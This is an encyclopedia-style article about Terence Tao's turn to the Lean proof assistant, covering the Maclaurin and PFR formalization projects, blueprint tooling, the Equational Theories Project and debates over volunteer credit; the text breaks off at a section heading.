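# Terence Tao, Kevin Buzzard and the Lean formalization community

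## How Tao came to use Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. To formalize a proof, a mathematician writes the statement and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by its logical rules. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a Fields Medalist, began to learn Lean in October 2023. He has since led projects in which dozens of volunteers formalized mathematics together. He had hoped for something like this since at least 2014, but for years formalization took far more effort than most proofs were worth. By the time he started, others had built the language, a large library of mathematics for it, and a forum where beginners could get answers.

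### Lean, Mathlib and the people around them

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in about 2014. Everything in Lean rests on a few primitive axioms, but writing proofs at that level is tedious. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, said in a 2022 Quanta Magazine interview (*Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*) that expanding (x + y)² from the axioms takes about 20 lines, though a schoolchild can do it in one step. Lean users therefore work with tactics, commands that make Lean build part of a proof automatically. A core program called the kernel, kept small so that a sceptic can read it, then checks the result.

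That design reduces the need for trust without removing it. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a bug that let Lean 4.33.1 accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and the next release candidate fixed it.

Lean itself contains hardly any mathematics. Even the real numbers are defined in Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have been formalizing since 2017. *The Lean proof assistant* (de Moura, 2023) reports that by February 2023 Mathlib had more than a million lines of code from over 200 people. Lean 4, the current version, is incompatible with Lean 3, so the community had to translate the whole library before it could be used in Lean 4.

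A newcomer soon discovers that every object in Lean needs a type. On paper "3" can be a natural number or a real number as the context requires. In Lean the choice can change the answer:

```
example : (3 : ℕ) / 2 = 1 := by norm_num
example : (3 : ℝ) / 2 = 1.5 := by sorry
```

In the top line, 3 is a natural number, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so the answer is 1. The tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic. In the line below, 3 is a real number, so the answer is 1.5. The keyword `sorry` stands in for the missing proof in that line. Lean gives a warning but continues, so later work can proceed before anyone supplies the proof. Rounding down can cause serious errors. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) described a formal inequality in which n^(3/2) meant n^1, because the 3/2 in the exponent was a division of natural numbers.

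The Lean Zulip has much of what a user needs to know about such traps. It is a public chat server, organized by channel and topic, where people ask questions and run projects. In Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao said the Lean community had thousands of people, and he gave Lean's library and community as reasons to prefer it to other systems.

Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, found Lean in 2017 after a talk by the mathematician Thomas Hales. He treated it as a puzzle game and stopped playing other computer games. According to the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, one goal of his Xena project is to rewrite Imperial's undergraduate mathematics curriculum in Lean. With Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot, he formalized perfectoid spaces, elaborate objects from current research in geometry. They wanted to show that Lean could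 handle modern mathematics, according to a review of a book on Lean on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Buzzard was campaigning too. In his slides *What makes a mathematician tick?*, he predicted that these tools would one day change mathematics, but only if mathematicians became involved, and he admitted that most of his colleagues had no interest. He took his case to the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians in a talk listed in Avigad's *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) as "The Rise of Formalism in Mathematics". The Lean community lists him as a Mathlib maintainer.

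Massot, a mathematician at the Université Paris-Saclay, has a somewhat different interest. His talk at Tao's 2023 workshop, *Formal mathematics for mathematicians and mathematics students* (Massot, 2023), focused on how formal methods could improve the way mathematicians explain their work rather than on proof checking. He also wrote the blueprint software that Tao later used to organize his projects.

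### From the 2014 panel to the 2023 workshop

On 10 November 2014, the first five winners of the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics, including Tao, sat on a panel at Stanford University. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, the journalist Hartnett quotes Tao's prediction that mathematicians might one day replace LaTeX, the typesetting system they use to write papers, with a language that software would convert into formal code. The software would give an error message wherever it could not follow a step. Hartnett adds that the moderator and the other winners found the idea preposterous.

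Notes from the time give a milder account. *Big Bucks for Big Breakthroughs*, on experimentalmath.info, paraphrases the discussion and warns that some attributions may be wrong. It reports that the moderator himself raised the subject by asking whether computers would eventually verify every new paper, and that Tao answered that he hoped so. Later Jacob Lurie, another of the winners, asked for a proof checker that did not take 100 times as long as writing the proof down. The time required was the main thing that kept most mathematicians from using proof checkers.

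Tao had a use for such a checker in large online collaborations. In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers launched the first Polymath project on his blog, inviting anyone to help solve a research problem in the comments. Tao joined in and later led some of the 15 projects that followed. He remarked at the outset that the suitable problems were those that split into simpler pieces, which people could work on in parallel. But anyone could post a mistake, so a moderator had to check each contribution by hand. Tao called this "a huge bottleneck" in a 2025 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, and recalled that the projects had only ten or so authors.

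Hartnett writes that Tao came to see computer verification as the missing piece during the 2010s, when the technology was still hopelessly far off. Tao's own posts suggest that he connected the idea with Lean only in 2023. In July 2022 he had begun to organize a workshop on how computers assist mathematical research, with Buzzard as one of the co-organizers. The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at UCLA hosted it on 13–17 February 2023, according to the event page, *Machine Assisted Proofs* (2023). Posting live from the sessions on Mastodon, Tao wrote after de Moura's talk that he had known Lean mainly as a proof assistant. He now saw that it could also support "truly massive mathematical collaborations", because nobody would need to review or trust the individual contributions. A reader asked in reply whether a Polymath project backed by Lean would succeed.

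The program also included a talk on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a theorem of Peter Scholze and had already drawn attention to Lean. Massot demonstrated software that turns a Lean proof into an interactive web page for human readers, and Tao called the demonstration impressive. Two months later, Tao gave his own lecture on the subject, *Machine Assisted Proofs* (Tao, 2023), at a mathematics institute in Berkeley, though he had still not formalized anything.

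According to Hartnett, Tao went into the workshop thinking that Lean would take months to learn, and Buzzard persuaded him to try it anyway. Tao also felt that he could hardly keep promoting machine-assisted proof without doing some himself. The evidence for Buzzard's role is Hartnett's reporting. Tao's posts from the workshop do not mention it, but it fits what Buzzard was doing in those years. The persuasion evidently did not work at once. Eight months after the workshop, on 9 October 2023, Tao announced on social media that he had decided "to finally get acquainted" with Lean 4, using AI tools for help where he needed it.

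### The Maclaurin project

For his first project Tao chose a short new paper of his own, on a question that Chin Ho Lee had posed on the forum MathOverflow. The paper, Tao (2023), in *A Maclaurin type inequality*, concerns the symmetric means of n real numbers. The k-th symmetric mean, s_k, is the average of all the products of k of those numbers, so that s_1 is their ordinary average and s_n is the product of them all. If no number is negative, a classical inequality of Maclaurin holds:

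s_1 ≥ (s_2)^(1/2) ≥ (s_3)^(1/3) ≥ … ≥ (s_n)^(1/n)

A small early mean therefore forces all the later ones to be small. Negative numbers break this. For 1, 1, −1, −1 the means s_1 and s_3 are both 0, yet s_4 is 1. Tao proved that two small means in a row are enough to restore control. For 1 ≤ k < ℓ ≤ n,

|s_ℓ|^(1/ℓ) ≤ C · max { (ℓ/k)^(1/2) |s_k|^(1/k), (ℓ/(k+1))^(1/2) |s_(k+1)|^(1/(k+1)) }

where C is a fixed constant. The written proof did not compute C. The Lean version had to, and gave 160e⁷, or about 175,461, which Tao describes as far from the best possible value.

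The mathematics is elementary, and Tao at first thought he might need a week. In a post of 17 October 2023 thanking a follower for a tip, he reported that the "obvious" facts were often the hardest to formalize. One example was that a polynomial that vanishes everywhere has only zero coefficients. Four days later he had finished formalizing a theorem whose proof fills less than a page of the paper. According to his post of 21 October 2023, the formal proof took 200 lines of Lean, about 50 of them for the details behind a single sentence, which asserted that the function log(eᵗ + a) is convex and then applied a standard inequality.

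Then he found a mistake. Before its main argument the paper derives a weaker inequality, one that other mathematicians had already obtained. The derivation bounds s_n in terms of s_(n−1) and s_(n−2), and repeats the step to work its way down. For k = 1 or 2, each step brings in a factor of 2n raised to the power

k / (2(n−k))

These powers are awkward to add up over many steps. Tao therefore replaced each with something slightly larger,

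(1/2) log((n−1)/(n−k−1))

which has the advantage that neighboring terms cancel: log(a/b) + log(b/c) is just log(a/c). The replacement is harmless as long as it stays finite. At n = 3 and k = 2, however, the denominator n−k−1 is 0 and the expression is infinite, while the power it replaced is only 1. An infinite upper bound is true and of no use.

Tao had missed this on paper. In Lean he had to show that the denominator was positive, which for k = 2 means proving 0 < n−3, but he had assumed only n > 2. He tried `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, which failed because n = 3 satisfies the assumption but not the goal. In a post of 24 October 2023, Tao called the bug small but non-trivial and sketched a repair: the argument still worked for n ≥ 8, and cruder methods would handle smaller n. The revised paper improves on this slightly, using the logarithm only for n ≥ 4 and repeating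 the original step, whose powers are all finite, for any fixed small n. A footnote credits Lean 4 with detecting the error.

The mistake was minor, since the inequality was already known and the main theorem still held as stated. But it illustrates the sort of error that formal checking is good at catching, an edge case in a routine estimate that an expert can miss because the general pattern is plainly right.

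The repair was tedious to formalize, taking about an hour for each line of proof. Tao's ignorance of Lean had slowed him down during the first week, but by his post of 27 October 2023 the tools were slowing him down instead.

### A request for `positivity`

Tao could not improve the tools by himself, but he could ask for improvements on the Lean Zulip. On 22 October, two days before he reported the bug, he started a thread about `positivity`, a tactic that proves that an expression is positive or non-negative from its structure. The thread, *Could positivity handle sums of squares?* (Tao, 2023), began with a minor nuisance. A sum of squares is obviously at least 0, but `positivity` could not prove it until the user typed two extra lines reducing the claim to the individual terms. Tao often had many such conditions to prove and wanted to prove them all with one command.

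The idea had come up before. Yaël Dillies, who used the tactic heavily, replied within half an hour that an attempt in Lean 3 had failed. The obstacle was that the tactic would have to step inside the sum, introduce a variable for the general term, prove that term non-negative and step back out. The mathematician Heather Macbeth recalled that Moritz Doll had proposed the same feature soon after the tactic first appeared. Doll had never tried it but thought it might be possible to do so the following weekend.

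Alex Best posted working code eight minutes after Doll's message and about six and a half hours after Tao's question. Best noted that it proved sums non-negative but never strictly positive, and that it assumed two of the types involved were at the same level in Lean's hierarchy of types. Dillies asked for strict positivity, which requires knowing that the sum has at least one term, and Best posted two more versions by early afternoon. Best also sent the code to Tao's project. Tao reported the same day that it was working fine there, and asked whether `positivity` could now also handle statements that begin "for all n".

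A minute later Buzzard wrote, "Ooh is that scope creep? :-)" He was joking, but people had disagreed earlier in the thread about how much a tactic should do. Tao took the question seriously and named three other theorems that had left him with similar "for all" conditions when he used them. Macbeth wrote a new tactic that did the obvious logical steps before calling `positivity`. Jireh Loreaux then pointed out that if introducing variables was all Tao cared about, he could type `intros` first, since that command does nothing when there is nothing to introduce. Tao had not known this, and it solved his problem less than 24 hours after his first message. Mario Carneiro, another Mathlib maintainer, later explained that he worried about scope because a tactic meant to handle every kind of side condition has no clear limit on what it should do.

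The assumption about levels came up again in December, when Best's code failed on work intended for Mathlib that Dillies tried it on. Dillies reported the fault, got advice from Carneiro and had a general version running two hours later. Mathlib's documentation now includes a `positivity` extension for finite sums. It proves that a sum is non-negative if all its terms are non-negative, and strictly positive if there is at least one term and all the terms are strictly positive. The documentation still lists a case that does not work, in which the user has assumed "for all n, f(n) is at least 0" but the tactic cannot find the inequality inside the "for all" statement.

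A similar exchange, involving a more powerful tactic, took place in June 2025 at Big Proof, a meeting on formal mathematics. Tao had mentioned in a talk how hard it was to prove in Lean that no two of the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} share an element. That evening Gallego Arias (2025) asked for details on the Zulip, in *c.f. Terence's talk and pairwise disjoint {1}, {2}, {3, 4}*. Buzzard replied that the person sitting next to him was sure `grind`, a general-purpose tactic not yet released, would prove it. Tao tried it, but it failed, and he posted the result. Gallego Arias found that an older tactic, `simp`, could prove a version that named the three sets separately.

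Early the next morning Kim Morrison, who was preparing `grind` for release, got it to prove Tao's version after marking seven definitions and lemmas for the tactic to use. Morrison added that it was "slightly premature to declare success", since this worked only on a test branch. Best had to write a new procedure in 2023, while by 2025 a procedure existed but the library had not been marked up for it. The work had become easier, but a beginner without access to Best or Morrison would have been stuck both times.

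### Hours and kilobytes

Tao finished the Maclaurin project in early November 2023. In a closing report on Mastodon, he estimated that it had taken perhaps a hundred hours over a month, about 20 times as long as writing the paper in LaTeX. The essential Lean files came to a little over 110 KB, about three times the 37 KB of the LaTeX source. Tao suggested that better tools might bring the time ratio down toward the size ratio. By June 2025 he estimated that formalizing a proof took about ten times as long as writing it out. These two estimates and Lurie's 100 in 2014 are personal impressions of different kinds of work, and nobody measured them in the same way, so the falling figures may not show steady progress.

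The growth was uneven. Hartnett writes that the hard parts of the proof were easy to formalize and the simple parts laborious. Tao's posts support the claim about the simple parts. It is less clear that the hard parts were easy, because the last three pages of the argument needed about 45 KB of Lean, or about two-fifths of the total.

Apart from the one bug, formalizing the paper in Lean revealed only very small typos. Tao found some mild simplifications but no deep insights, and he had not expected any from such an elementary paper. He noticed that working in Lean pushed him to plan ahead and split off many small lemmas, whereas he tends to favor long arguments in a single stream. Only revision was faster than on paper, because when he changed a hypothesis at the start of a long argument, the compiler flagged the later steps that no longer worked.

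Tao credited ChatGPT for help with syntax, the coding assistant Copilot for completing lines, search tools for finding lemmas in Mathlib, and the Zulip for "folklore" he could find nowhere else. New or improved tactics from other users, including `positivity`, also sped up his work, especially in the last week. He kept a public phrasebook of problems he encountered and their solutions, and one reader replied that the notes were very helpful.

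In that report, Tao considered whether he would formalize another paper soon and said he probably would not do so alone, because it had taken much more time than he expected. He had enjoyed the unplanned collaboration, though, and could see himself contributing to a larger one. On 13 November, a week after saying on his blog that the Maclaurin formalization was done, he asked for volunteers on the Lean Zulip.

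## How Tao's projects divided proofs among volunteers

Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had just proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture, which Katalin Marton first proposed. Tao wanted to formalize the 28-page proof, although he was already confident that it was correct. In *Welcome!* (Tao, 2023), the thread that opened the project, he wrote that he mainly wanted to understand how people formalize mathematics together.

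### The theorem

The conjecture concerns strings of n bits, added position by position without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Mathematicians write F₂ⁿ for the set of all such strings. If A is a set of strings, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. When A is a subgroup, adding its members never leads outside it, and A + A is just A. The conjecture says that a set for which A + A is not much larger than A must be close to a subgroup. Gowers, Green and colleagues (2023), in *On a conjecture of Marton*, proved it in this form:

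If |A + A| ≤ K|A|, then at most 2K¹² cosets of some subgroup H cover A, and H has at most |A| elements.

A coset is a copy of H shifted by a fixed string. The achievement is a bound that is a fixed power of K. The first bound, by Imre Ruzsa, was 2K² · 2^(K⁴), which grows far faster.

The proof replaces sets with random variables. The entropy H(X) measures how unpredictable a random variable X is, and the paper uses it to define a distance between two variables,

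d[X; Y] = H(X′ − Y′) − ½H(X′) − ½H(Y′)

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y. Given two variables A₁ and A₂, one looks for the pair X₁, X₂ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

τ = d[X₁; X₂] + (1/9) d[A₁; X₁] + (1/9) d[A₂; X₂]

τ has a smallest value. Most of the paper is a proof that whenever d[X₁; X₂] is positive, some other pair has a smaller τ, so d[X₁; X₂] must be 0 at the minimum. Two variables at distance 0 are spread evenly over cosets of a single subgroup H. For the pair X₁ = A₂, X₂ = A₁, τ is 11/9 times d[A₁; A₂]. The minimum is no larger, so the distances from A₁ and A₂ to H add up to at most 11 · d[A₁; A₂]. About a page of further argument turns this bound back into the statement about sets.

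These steps are largely independent. In the Lean project, Kalle Kytölä completed the proof that a minimum exists, Arend Mellendijk completed the step that lowers τ, and Sébastien Gouëzel completed the case where the distance is 0.

### What a blueprint contains

Bhavik Mehta, who had agreed to join, advised Tao to start by writing a blueprint, a version of the proof in LaTeX with more detail than a paper would have. One of the many small facts it had to include was the inequality

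H(X,Y|Z) ≤ H(X|Z) + H(Y|Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the average entropy that X still has once Z is known, with each value z of Z weighted by its probability. The inequality follows from the simpler H(X,Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y), which holds for every probability distribution and therefore for the distribution given Z = z. Averaging over z with the same weights gives the result.

A blueprint entry for it might look like this (the labels are invented):

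```
\begin{lemma}\label{cond-subadditive}
  \uses{cond-entropy-def}
  \lean{condEntropy_pair_le} \leanok
  H(X,Y|Z) \leq H(X|Z) + H(Y|Z).
\end{lemma}
\begin{proof}
  \uses{subadditive}
  Apply the unconditional inequality for each value
  of Z, and average.
\end{proof}
```

The tag `\lean` gives the name of the matching Lean theorem, and `\uses` lists the definitions and lemmas the entry relies on. The author adds `\leanok` to a statement when its Lean version is satisfactory, and to a proof when the Lean proof is finished. In this entry, the statement is in Lean but the Lean proof is still missing.

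The software uses these tags to draw a dependency graph with a node for each entry. In the PFR project, a blue node was a lemma ready to be proved, and a green node was one with a finished proof. A volunteer who chose the lemma above would need the unconditional inequality and the definition of conditional entropy, but nothing about Marton's conjecture. The proof of the unconditional inequality could still be a `sorry`. In a post of 19 November, Tao (2023) described this as a "decoupling" that let people prove a lemma without following the whole argument, and let mathematicians who did follow it work on the blueprint without knowing how Lean works.

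A node can therefore turn green before the nodes it depends on do. On 22 November Tao offered the final theorem as a task, although most of its prerequisites had no proof yet. Gouëzel claimed it the next morning and had finished by 27 November, about a week before the last prerequisite was finished.

### Setting up the project

On 13 November Tao asked in *Blueprint for Lean 4* (Tao, 2023) whether Massot's software worked with the current version of Lean. It did, through a recent adaptation by the user Utensil Song. Buzzard recommended running the project from its own Zulip channel, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment had done, and Johan Commelin created one about an hour after Tao's question. Yaël Dillies, who had recently set up a blueprint for another project, offered that night to set one up for Tao. A skeleton was online by 15 November.

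Tao asked what made such projects work. Buzzard replied that the blueprint of the Liquid Tensor Experiment had grown alongside the Lean code, and that people could divide the work because there was a good supply of `sorry`s to claim, each a well-defined task. Tao asked how early the definitions were needed. Adam Topaz explained that many definitions had also begun as `sorry`s. Contributors can state a few lemmas about how an object should behave, leave them unproved, and use them before anyone has defined the object.

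Some definitions could not be postponed, however, and the group had to decide how general to make the definition of entropy. Tao listed four levels of generality, from variables with finitely many values on a finite probability space up to variables with countably many values on any probability space. The proof needed only the simplest, but a more general version would be more useful to Mathlib. The group chose a definition that allowed any probability space but required the values to come from a finite set.

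The restriction to finite sets caused trouble in December, when the volunteers began to extend the result to the integers. A blueprint makes it easy to share out proofs, but a change to a basic definition affects everyone's work at once. In *Outstanding tasks, version 7.0* (Tao, 2023), Tao listed 19 files that might need changes before a variable could take finitely many values in an infinite set. The first took him most of a day. He then found that the project's method of making independent copies of two variables could produce copies with infinitely many values, even when the originals had finitely many. He solved this by changing the copies on an event of probability zero, and finished after about four days.

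Tao was also unsure how detailed the blueprint should be. He had assumed it should match the Lean code almost line by line, and had given even trivial corollaries their own entries. Dillies suggested in *Blueprint is starting!* (Tao, 2023) that easy results did not each need an entry, and Massot pointed out that a single entry could link to several Lean theorems. Massot's main advice was to keep writing the blueprint and stating lemmas, and to have people announce on Zulip what they were working on.

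### The lists of outstanding tasks

The task lists began on 21 November, when a newcomer, Jonas Bayer, asked in *Update thread!* (Tao, 2023) for a suitable first lemma. Bayer had worked mainly in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Tao replied with 11 numbered tasks, six of them fairly short, and included links to the blueprint and hints about the proofs. He also recorded who was working on each task. Bayer claimed the first task that day.

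The next day, Tao posted a new list of 22 tasks in *New version of "outstanding tasks"* (Tao, 2023). Volunteers claimed tasks by replying, and Tao added their names. Buzzard, who was planning to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote that the lists were very useful and that the Liquid Tensor Experiment had nothing like them. Participants in that project had mostly talked among themselves about what to do next. Tao thought that a project as large as Buzzard's would need an automated tool, perhaps a Zulip bot.

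Volunteers were taking tasks so fast that Tao had to hurry to keep the blueprint ahead of them. He split one section into six small pieces, which he thought might suit beginners. Volunteers could split tasks too. Kyle Miller took on a bound that depended on two quantities being equal. The paper deals with this in a clause, by exchanging the names of two variables, but in Lean it needed its own proof. Miller proved the rest and left the equality for someone else. Tao put it back on the list, and Mantas Baksys proved it.

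By 27 November Massot could not find an unclaimed lemma. In *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0* (Tao, 2023), Tao offered him an extension to infinite groups and wrote a formal statement for it. Massot noticed that the statement differed from what Tao intended. Mathlib's function for the size of a set, `Nat.card`, returns 0 if the set is infinite, so for an infinite A the condition |A + A| ≤ K|A| would become 0 ≤ 0, which is always true. Lean would not flag this error. Massot had already written a correct statement, and he finished the proof the next day.

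Mistakes of this kind explain why Tao (2023) wrote on Mastodon that day that changes to the blueprint need much more attention from people than filled-in `sorry`s, for which automatic checks can do most of the reviewing. For larger projects, he suggested separate groups for the blueprint, the Lean proofs and the administration, and perhaps another to write tactics. He was replying to Buzzard, who, posting as xenaproject (2023), had praised the way Tao broke proofs into lemmas that took one or a few sessions to formalize.

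### Completion

Technical details about the properties of independent random variables slowed the last stretch. To fill the final `sorry`, Tao needed one small self-contained lemma, which Commelin supplied within minutes. On 5 December 2023, 22 days after the project opened, Tao announced that Lean had accepted the whole proof. Hartnett's article about Tao stops before this point.

In the announcement, *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (Tao, 2023), Tao thanked 19 volunteers by name and apologized to anyone he had missed. Plus magazine's *proof assistants part 2* puts the number of participants at about thirty, some of them computer scientists or people who enjoyed puzzles. Tao estimated that he wrote about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating people, and concluded that a mathematician could lead such a project without being a skilled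 Lean programmer. Rémy Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines, all on the entropy facts restated in an appendix to the paper.

Floris van Doorn wrote that the blueprint was detailed enough for a Lean expert to formalize a lemma without knowing its context. Tao replied that he had begun to see the blueprint as its own programming language, "Lean pseudocode", which people compile instead of computers. He found it much easier to learn than Lean.

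Massot went further, writing that every Lean user loses time to technical problems, but that in his experience the real limit on speed is vague mathematical understanding. A detailed blueprint helps because its author has already removed the vagueness. The PFR project partly supports him. Van Doorn's comment fits his claim, but independent variables held the project up even though the authors understood them perfectly well.

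The volunteers then extended the result. Jyun-Jie Liao had lowered the exponent from 12 to 11, and Gouëzel finished formalizing Liao's proof on 17 December. For the last part, he could copy the old proof and change a constant wherever Lean reported an error. Tao valued this check more than the original one because he and his coauthors had reviewed the new argument less often, and the first version of its blueprint had some nontrivial typos. In May 2025, *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0* (Tao, 2025) reported that Gouëzel had brought the exponent in the Lean version down to 9.

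### Repairing the blueprint software

Massot had written the blueprint software for Lean 3 in 2020, and had no time to adapt it properly when users asked for a Lean 4 version. Utensil Song quickly produced one by changing about ten lines of Python. It lacked the Lean 3 version's check that every theorem named in a `\lean` tag existed, so a blueprint could link to theorems that did not exist. Song later wrote a separate command for the check.

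The colors were also unreliable because people set them by hand with `\leanok`. On 22 November Tao discovered that the graph showed conditional independence as defined when nobody had defined it, which was holding up other tasks. Mario Carneiro was surprised to learn how the tag worked and argued that software could determine whether a proof was finished. Tao partly agreed, but noted that a statement may compile without being what one wants to prove, so checking that a statement is satisfactory would be harder to automate.

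In the thread *CFP* (Han, 2023), where Jesse Michael Han of the company Morph Labs had asked for ideas, Carneiro also wondered whether blueprints had to be in LaTeX, which limited what the software could do. Massot wanted to keep LaTeX so that anyone could write a blueprint. A few days later, in *Weak PFR over the integers* (Bloom, 2023), the mathematician Thomas Bloom showed why this mattered when he announced a new blueprint chapter for others to formalize but admitted that he did not fully understand git, the system for submitting it.

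After the PFR project, Buzzard asked for red nodes to mark results that had neither a Lean proof nor a written one, so that blue could keep meaning "probably feasible in a few sessions". He also suggested giving each node an issue, a discussion page on the code-hosting site GitHub, where people could claim the node. Two volunteers had once worked on the same PFR task without knowing it.

Massot released a substantial rewrite of the software in January 2024, splitting it into three packages, one of which draws dependency graphs and has nothing to do with Lean. According to *blueprint changes* (Massot, 2024), authors could now mark an entry `\notready`, which gave it an orange border, and link it to a GitHub issue with `\discussion`. These features came close to what Buzzard had asked for. As Tao had requested in December, a darker shade now marked completed nodes whose prerequisites were also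 all complete. The software also removed redundant arrows from the graph.

Alex Kontorovich responded that he and Ian Jauslin had been writing the LaTeX inside comments in the Lean files and extracting the blueprint from there. Kontorovich found that an AI coding assistant often produced the right Lean statement when the LaTeX was directly above it. Massot answered that the consensus was to keep the LaTeX separate, so that people who didn't know Lean could write and maintain it.

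### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024 Tao launched a project on magmas. Nobody could write its blueprint in advance, because nobody had the proofs. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into a third and need not obey any rules. One can then impose a law and ask which other laws follow. For example, the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x does not imply the associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. If x ◇ y is the average of two numbers, the order makes no difference, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2.

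There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, not counting changes of notation. The project set out to decide, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues report in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that the participants answered the last one on 14 April 2025.

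There were too many questions to handle one by one, so participants looked for arguments that settled many at once. If a law has the form x = (some expression without x), the right-hand side stays the same whatever x is, so all elements must be equal and every other law follows. In total, 1,496 of the laws turned out to force all elements to be equal. To refute an implication, participants looked for a magma that satisfied the first law but not the second. Computers searched through small multiplication tables, and a single table could refute many implications.

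Participants formalized 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones directly in Lean. The remaining answers follow by chaining implications or by reversing the order of the operation throughout. Programs outside Lean derive these answers, because Lean would take too long to compile all 22 million results as theorems. Lean has therefore checked the results from which the rest follow, but not the complete table as a single theorem.

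There was no proof to divide up in advance, so the dependency graph lost its usual role, and the participants built other tools to show which implications were still open. The blueprint became a record of the methods they had found. For the hardest cases, contributors still used it much as they had for PFR. Proving that law 1729 does not imply law 817, for example, took several months, as contributors revised the blueprint and the Lean code together. The final proof is just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

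More than fifty people contributed. Tao's hand-kept lists had taken a lot of organizers' time in the PFR project, so Bolan and colleagues automated the procedure on GitHub:

1. An organizer posts a task as a GitHub issue, often after a discussion on the Zulip.
2. A volunteer claims it by commenting. A script ensures that only one person holds the task at a time.
3. The volunteer works on it and submits the code, or gives up the claim so that someone else can take over.
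4. Scripts check that the whole project still compiles and run further checks on the proofs, while other people review the code.
5. If there are no problems, the code goes into the main project and the script marks the task as complete.

This is close to the system of claimable issues that Buzzard had suggested after PFR, and his project on Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted it.

The participants also asked which implications hold for all finite magmas. At least 820 more do, because a function from a finite set to itself that never gives the same output twice must reach every element, which is not true of infinite sets. One question remained open in the December 2025 report: whether every finite magma that satisfies law 677 also satisfies law 255. Its mirror image, which reverses the order of the operation, was also open. The implication fails for at least one infinite magma. Bolan and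 colleagues suspect that it fails for finite magmas too, but most of the project's methods for building counterexamples do not work on it.

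## Did Tao's example bring mathematicians to Lean?

Tao's projects attracted volunteers, and his involvement drew attention to Lean, but it is much harder to show that other mathematicians took up Lean because of him. Nobody seems to have measured his effect separately, and the community was growing before October 2023. Three mathematicians who have written about why they started using Lean all give other reasons.

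### Fame and speed

When Tao announced the end of the PFR project in December 2023, he was encouraged that he had been able to lead it while writing so little of the code. Johan Commelin replied that this might not work for everyone. He wrote that Tao had received a lot of help because an "A-team" had just proved an open conjecture and the project was high-profile.

Massot was blunter, saying that a Peter Scholze or a Terence Tao could launch a project on the Zulip and instantly have 15 people working on it, but "It simply doesn't work otherwise." He gave two examples of projects that got no such rush of volunteers. One was flt-regular, which proved Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents known as regular primes and finished the same week as PFR. The other, which *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) credits to Massot and two others, formalized a proof that a sphere can be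 turned inside out without creasing if the surface may pass through itself. Both projects succeeded, but much more slowly.

However, the three projects differed in more than their leaders' fame. Buzzard said in the same discussion that a new combinatorics paper often stays fairly close to the axioms, while one in algebraic number theory may depend on thousands of pages of earlier work. Mauricio Collares pointed out that the PFR conjecture was central to its field, regardless of who proved it. Tao's fame is probably a better explanation for how quickly people joined than for how quickly they finished.

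Many of the people who joined also knew Lean already. Utensil Song wrote that a significant portion of the Lean experts on Mathlib had worked on PFR, and that most other projects could not expect this. Some participants were newcomers, including a hobbyist with the username llllvvuu, who had not found another way to engage with mathematics since college. But Hartnett writes that Tao's own coauthors, Gowers, Green and Manners, were not especially interested in taking the time to learn Lean.

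Massot also noted that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared online during the three weeks the project took to formalize one. Even allowing for papers not worth formalizing, he estimated that formalization was about 1,000 times behind. This compares one team's output with the whole profession's, so it does not mean that a paper takes 1,000 times longer to formalize than to write. More teams would narrow the gap, but Song said there were too few experts to form many teams like this one.

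Massot also doubted that enthusiasm would last through a blueprint of thousands of pages. The Equational Theories Project lends his doubt some support. According to Hartnett, many volunteers drifted away once few questions remained, and by the end of March 2025 the project had been stuck on the last four for several weeks.

A project without Tao or Scholze could still attract a group. Floris van Doorn led one to formalize a generalization of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series. In *Lessons from the Carleson project*, van Doorn (2026) calls it a community-driven collaboration and dates it from June 2024 to July 2025. It took 13 months, compared with three weeks for PFR, which fits Massot's view that others can finish large projects but have to wait longer.

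### Credit for contributors

Commelin also worried that nobody knew how the mathematical community would credit people who formalize proofs, or how much the work would count when they applied for jobs. Tao said he was happy to mention contributions in letters of reference, and that he and his coauthors would link to the Lean project in the next version of their paper. He was less sure about naming contributors in the paper, because someone would have to decide how large a contribution deserved a mention.

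Tao also mentioned plans for a formalization journal. He considered a points system, or bounties that mathematicians could offer for proofs of particular lemmas, but thought such measures should play at most a secondary role because people could game them.

Credit has improved since then, at least in publications. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) cites the first volume of a specialist journal, the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*. The report on the Equational Theories Project has 34 authors, according to *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), so most of the more than fifty contributors were named as authors.

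There are also some paid positions. *Growing Mathlib* lists Commelin among those affiliated with the Lean FRO, a nonprofit set up in 2023 to develop Lean. It is less clear that formalizing a proof helps anyone get a university post. Alper (2025), in *Embracing AI and Formalization*, complains that academia still offers little incentive to develop tools for Lean, which is a related kind of work.

### The Prime Number Theorem project

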